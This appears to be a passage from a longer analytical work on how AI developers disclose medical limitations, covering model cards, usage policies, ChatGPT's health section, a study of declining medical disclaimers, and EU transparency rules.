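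The published cards for three general-purpose models describe limitations, but a patient with a rash could not use them to decide whether to trust an answer. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported a score of 46.2% on the hard part of HealthBench, a test in which doctors write the marking criteria for each conversation, and said that its models are not intended to diagnose or treat disease. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists invented facts and weak causal reasoning among the model's general limitations. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from the same year, deals mainly with dangerous misuse and with the model's own conduct, such as deception.

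Meta's model card for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, named 12 supported languages and put all others out of scope. It also stated that Meta had tested the model on no more than five images at a time. A company planning a medical app in Polish could tell from the card that it would have to do its own testing.

The usage policies are firmer about medicine. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. The other three policies in the table are older, and their developers may have revised them since.

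| Developer | Date | Rule on medical uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Tools that give other people advice requiring a licence need "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. Nobody may imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | A qualified professional must review medical guidance before it reaches consumers, and the deployer must disclose the use of AI |
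| Google | December 2024 | Automated healthcare decisions that could harm people's rights need human supervision. Nobody may deceive people with claims of medical expertise |
| Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | Nobody may use the model for the unlicensed practice of medicine |

None of these rules depends on how often the model fails, so OpenAI's policy could stay the same if its model made half or twice as many medical errors. The rules are about who takes responsibility for the advice, so a company can follow them all without knowing how well the model reads blood tests. They also leave a lot of room for interpretation, since a doctor's "appropriate involvement" could mean reading every answer or approving the app's design once.

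The developers also differ in what they can do when someone breaks the rules. OpenAI monitors the use of its services and can withdraw access. Meta can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded, so it makes its policy part of the licence and would have to go to court to enforce it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which contains no rules on use. A clinic that used R1 for diagnosis on its own computers would not breach the licence, although medical law would still apply.

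Some licence terms are unrelated to performance. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, does not grant companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that accept images. This restriction is not evidence that the model performs badly on European images.

### "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment"

OpenAI's products show how hard it is to keep a general model out of medicine. *Usage policies* (2025), the single set of rules that the company adopted for all its products on 29 October 2025, banned using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

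ChatGPT continued to answer medical questions. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* told clients that the tools would work as before and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that Google and Anthropic use disclaimers about legal advice in the same way.

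Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced a health section for ChatGPT that can read a user's medical records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the section can help users understand recent test results and prepare for appointments, but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. The number had passed 300 million by the time OpenAI opened the section to US users in July 2026 (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Executives repeated at the launch that the section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

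Users may not notice when they cross the boundary set by the exclusion. Suppose a woman connects her medical records to ChatGPT and asks why she is always tired. ChatGPT can explain that her ferritin, which reflects the body's iron stores, is low. If it adds that she probably has an iron deficiency, most people would call that a diagnosis, but she could have drawn the same conclusion from the explanation alone.

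The exclusion also has a legal function. In the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and a product that its maker sells for diagnosis may need the kind of review that the eye-screening device went through. This legal function doesn't make the exclusion dishonest. People want help organising records and preparing questions for a doctor, so the health section would probably still attract users if everyone obeyed the limit, which is the test suggested for the Porto company's "wellness indicator".

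In the November 2026 policy, the ban on licensed advice covers "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. This is clearer for patients, since someone who asks about their own rash is not offering a tool to anyone. A start-up that used OpenAI's model to explain patients' records might need a doctor's involvement, depending on whether its answers counted as licensed advice. But the policy binds OpenAI's customers, so it does not impose the same condition on OpenAI's own health section. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions clearer requirements for "high-stakes uses" but does not single out this change.

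Those requirements forbid customers from automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. They matter more now that models can act as well as answer. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from 16 November 2026, introduces agents that operate healthcare software on a user's behalf. Unlike a doctor who misuses a sepsis score, an agent that submits a prescription acts inside the software. The deployer can therefore make the agent wait for a named person's approval, although the software still can't verify that the person read the prescription before clicking.

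In July 2026, a day before ChatGPT's health section launched in the US, a lawsuit over the chatbot's medical advice sought to block the section. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tesla relied on its warnings in much the same way, but a jury still found it partly responsible for the crash on Card Sound Road.

### Fewer disclaimers in the answers

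Few patients read a usage policy, so most see a statement of a model's limits only if the answer includes one. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include such a statement. They collected 500 commonly searched questions, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They added 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

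Between February and April 2025, the researchers asked each language model every question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice. Suggesting seeing a doctor did not count.

Models released in 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of answers to the written questions. The share fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. Across all years, disclaimers were rarer where a mistake could do quick harm. They appeared in 4.8% of answers on emergencies and 2.5% on medication, compared with 12.6% on mental health.

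The direction of the change is clear, but the 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. One model also accounts for most of the 2024 average. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of medical images for which models gave disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs, or about 41% on average. The other three models from 2025 gave almost none, so the average across all four is about 10%, roughly half the 2023 rate.

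Models that were better at interpreting the medical images gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor, and users may trust a fluent answer too much. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is.

The second half of that proposal is better than the first. "I am an AI, not a doctor" applies equally to every medical answer, which is the same fault as in the mushroom app's blanket disclaimer. "Chest pain that spreads to your arm can be a heart attack, so call an ambulance now" is far more useful, but the study would not have counted it as a disclaimer. The fall in disclaimers is good evidence that models stopped repeating a standard sentence, but doctors would have to check the advice to determine whether it became less safe.

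The researchers also used the models through the developer API. ChatGPT and similar apps may show their own warnings alongside an answer, and the researchers recommend comparing the API with the apps.

### The EU's form and the Transparency Index

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

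In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. The code includes a standard documentation form, on which the developer describes the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, in a recommended 200 words. The developer also describes the kinds of system that others can or should not build the model into, and attaches its usage policy or states that it has none.

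The form has no separate entry for limitations or failure rates. A developer could fill the 200 words with uses such as translation and programming and never mention that the model is worse at one of them. Companies that build on the model can ask for more information about its limitations, and a developer that signed the code should normally answer within 14 days. But the companies have to know what to ask, and the answer may never become public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure.

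*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they tell the public. The average fell to 40, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, according to a summary (aicatnews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The previous edition's average was 58, but the researchers have since added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The drop therefore doesn't show how much any one company cut back its disclosures.

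A high score also doesn't guarantee a reliable model, because the index rewards disclosure. Like any list of limits, the index can fall behind new model versions. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 as OpenAI's entry, although OpenAI had replaced o3 with GPT-5 four months before the index came out.

### Who should state the limits

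One view is that limits should be stated for the product a deployer builds, not for the model underneath. A hospital that uses a general model to summarise discharge letters can specify the patients, the type of letter and what staff may do with the summary. It can also test the model on 300 of its own letters and count the serious errors in the summaries. The model's developer knows none of this, and a warning broad enough to cover every hospital would be as vague as "may not generalize well for all use cases". Hospitals that use the second version of Epic's sepsis model are already in this position.

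The opposing view is that the developer must still state where the model is unreliable. If a model tends to misread drug doses in scanned documents, thousands of deployers will inherit the fault. It would be wasteful for each of them to discover it separately, and many won't check for it. A three-person start-up has nobody to grade 300 discharge letters, while the developer has test results on many subjects and knows something about how people use the model in its own services.

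The developer has the stronger duty for uses that it knows are common. Nobody can list every use of ChatGPT, but OpenAI has counted the people who ask it about health. Suppose doctors graded 3,000 randomly chosen health conversations and found no serious error. By the 3/*n* rule, there could still be up to 300,000 serious errors a week if 300 million people each had one conversation a week. To lower that limit to 3,000, the doctors would need to grade about 300,000 conversations without finding a serious error. This would be a huge task but perhaps not impossible, since OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians have given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. OpenAI would also need users' permission to sample their conversations, and it would have to repeat at least part of the work for each new model.

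Results broken down by topic would give deployers a starting point. If the developer reported serious errors in 0.1% of answers about diet and 2% of answers about drug interactions, a pharmacy chain would know to test the answers about drug interactions first and have a pharmacist review them. The chain would still have to state the limits of its own product, because only the chain knows its customers and how its staff use the answers.

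This division of labour doesn't work when the developer is also the deployer. OpenAI itself chose the population, inputs and purpose of ChatGPT's health section, so even on the first view it owes users the kind of statement a hospital would owe its staff. "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is a start, but it includes no failure rate, and the tired woman with low ferritin can't learn from it which parts of the answer she should check with her doctor.
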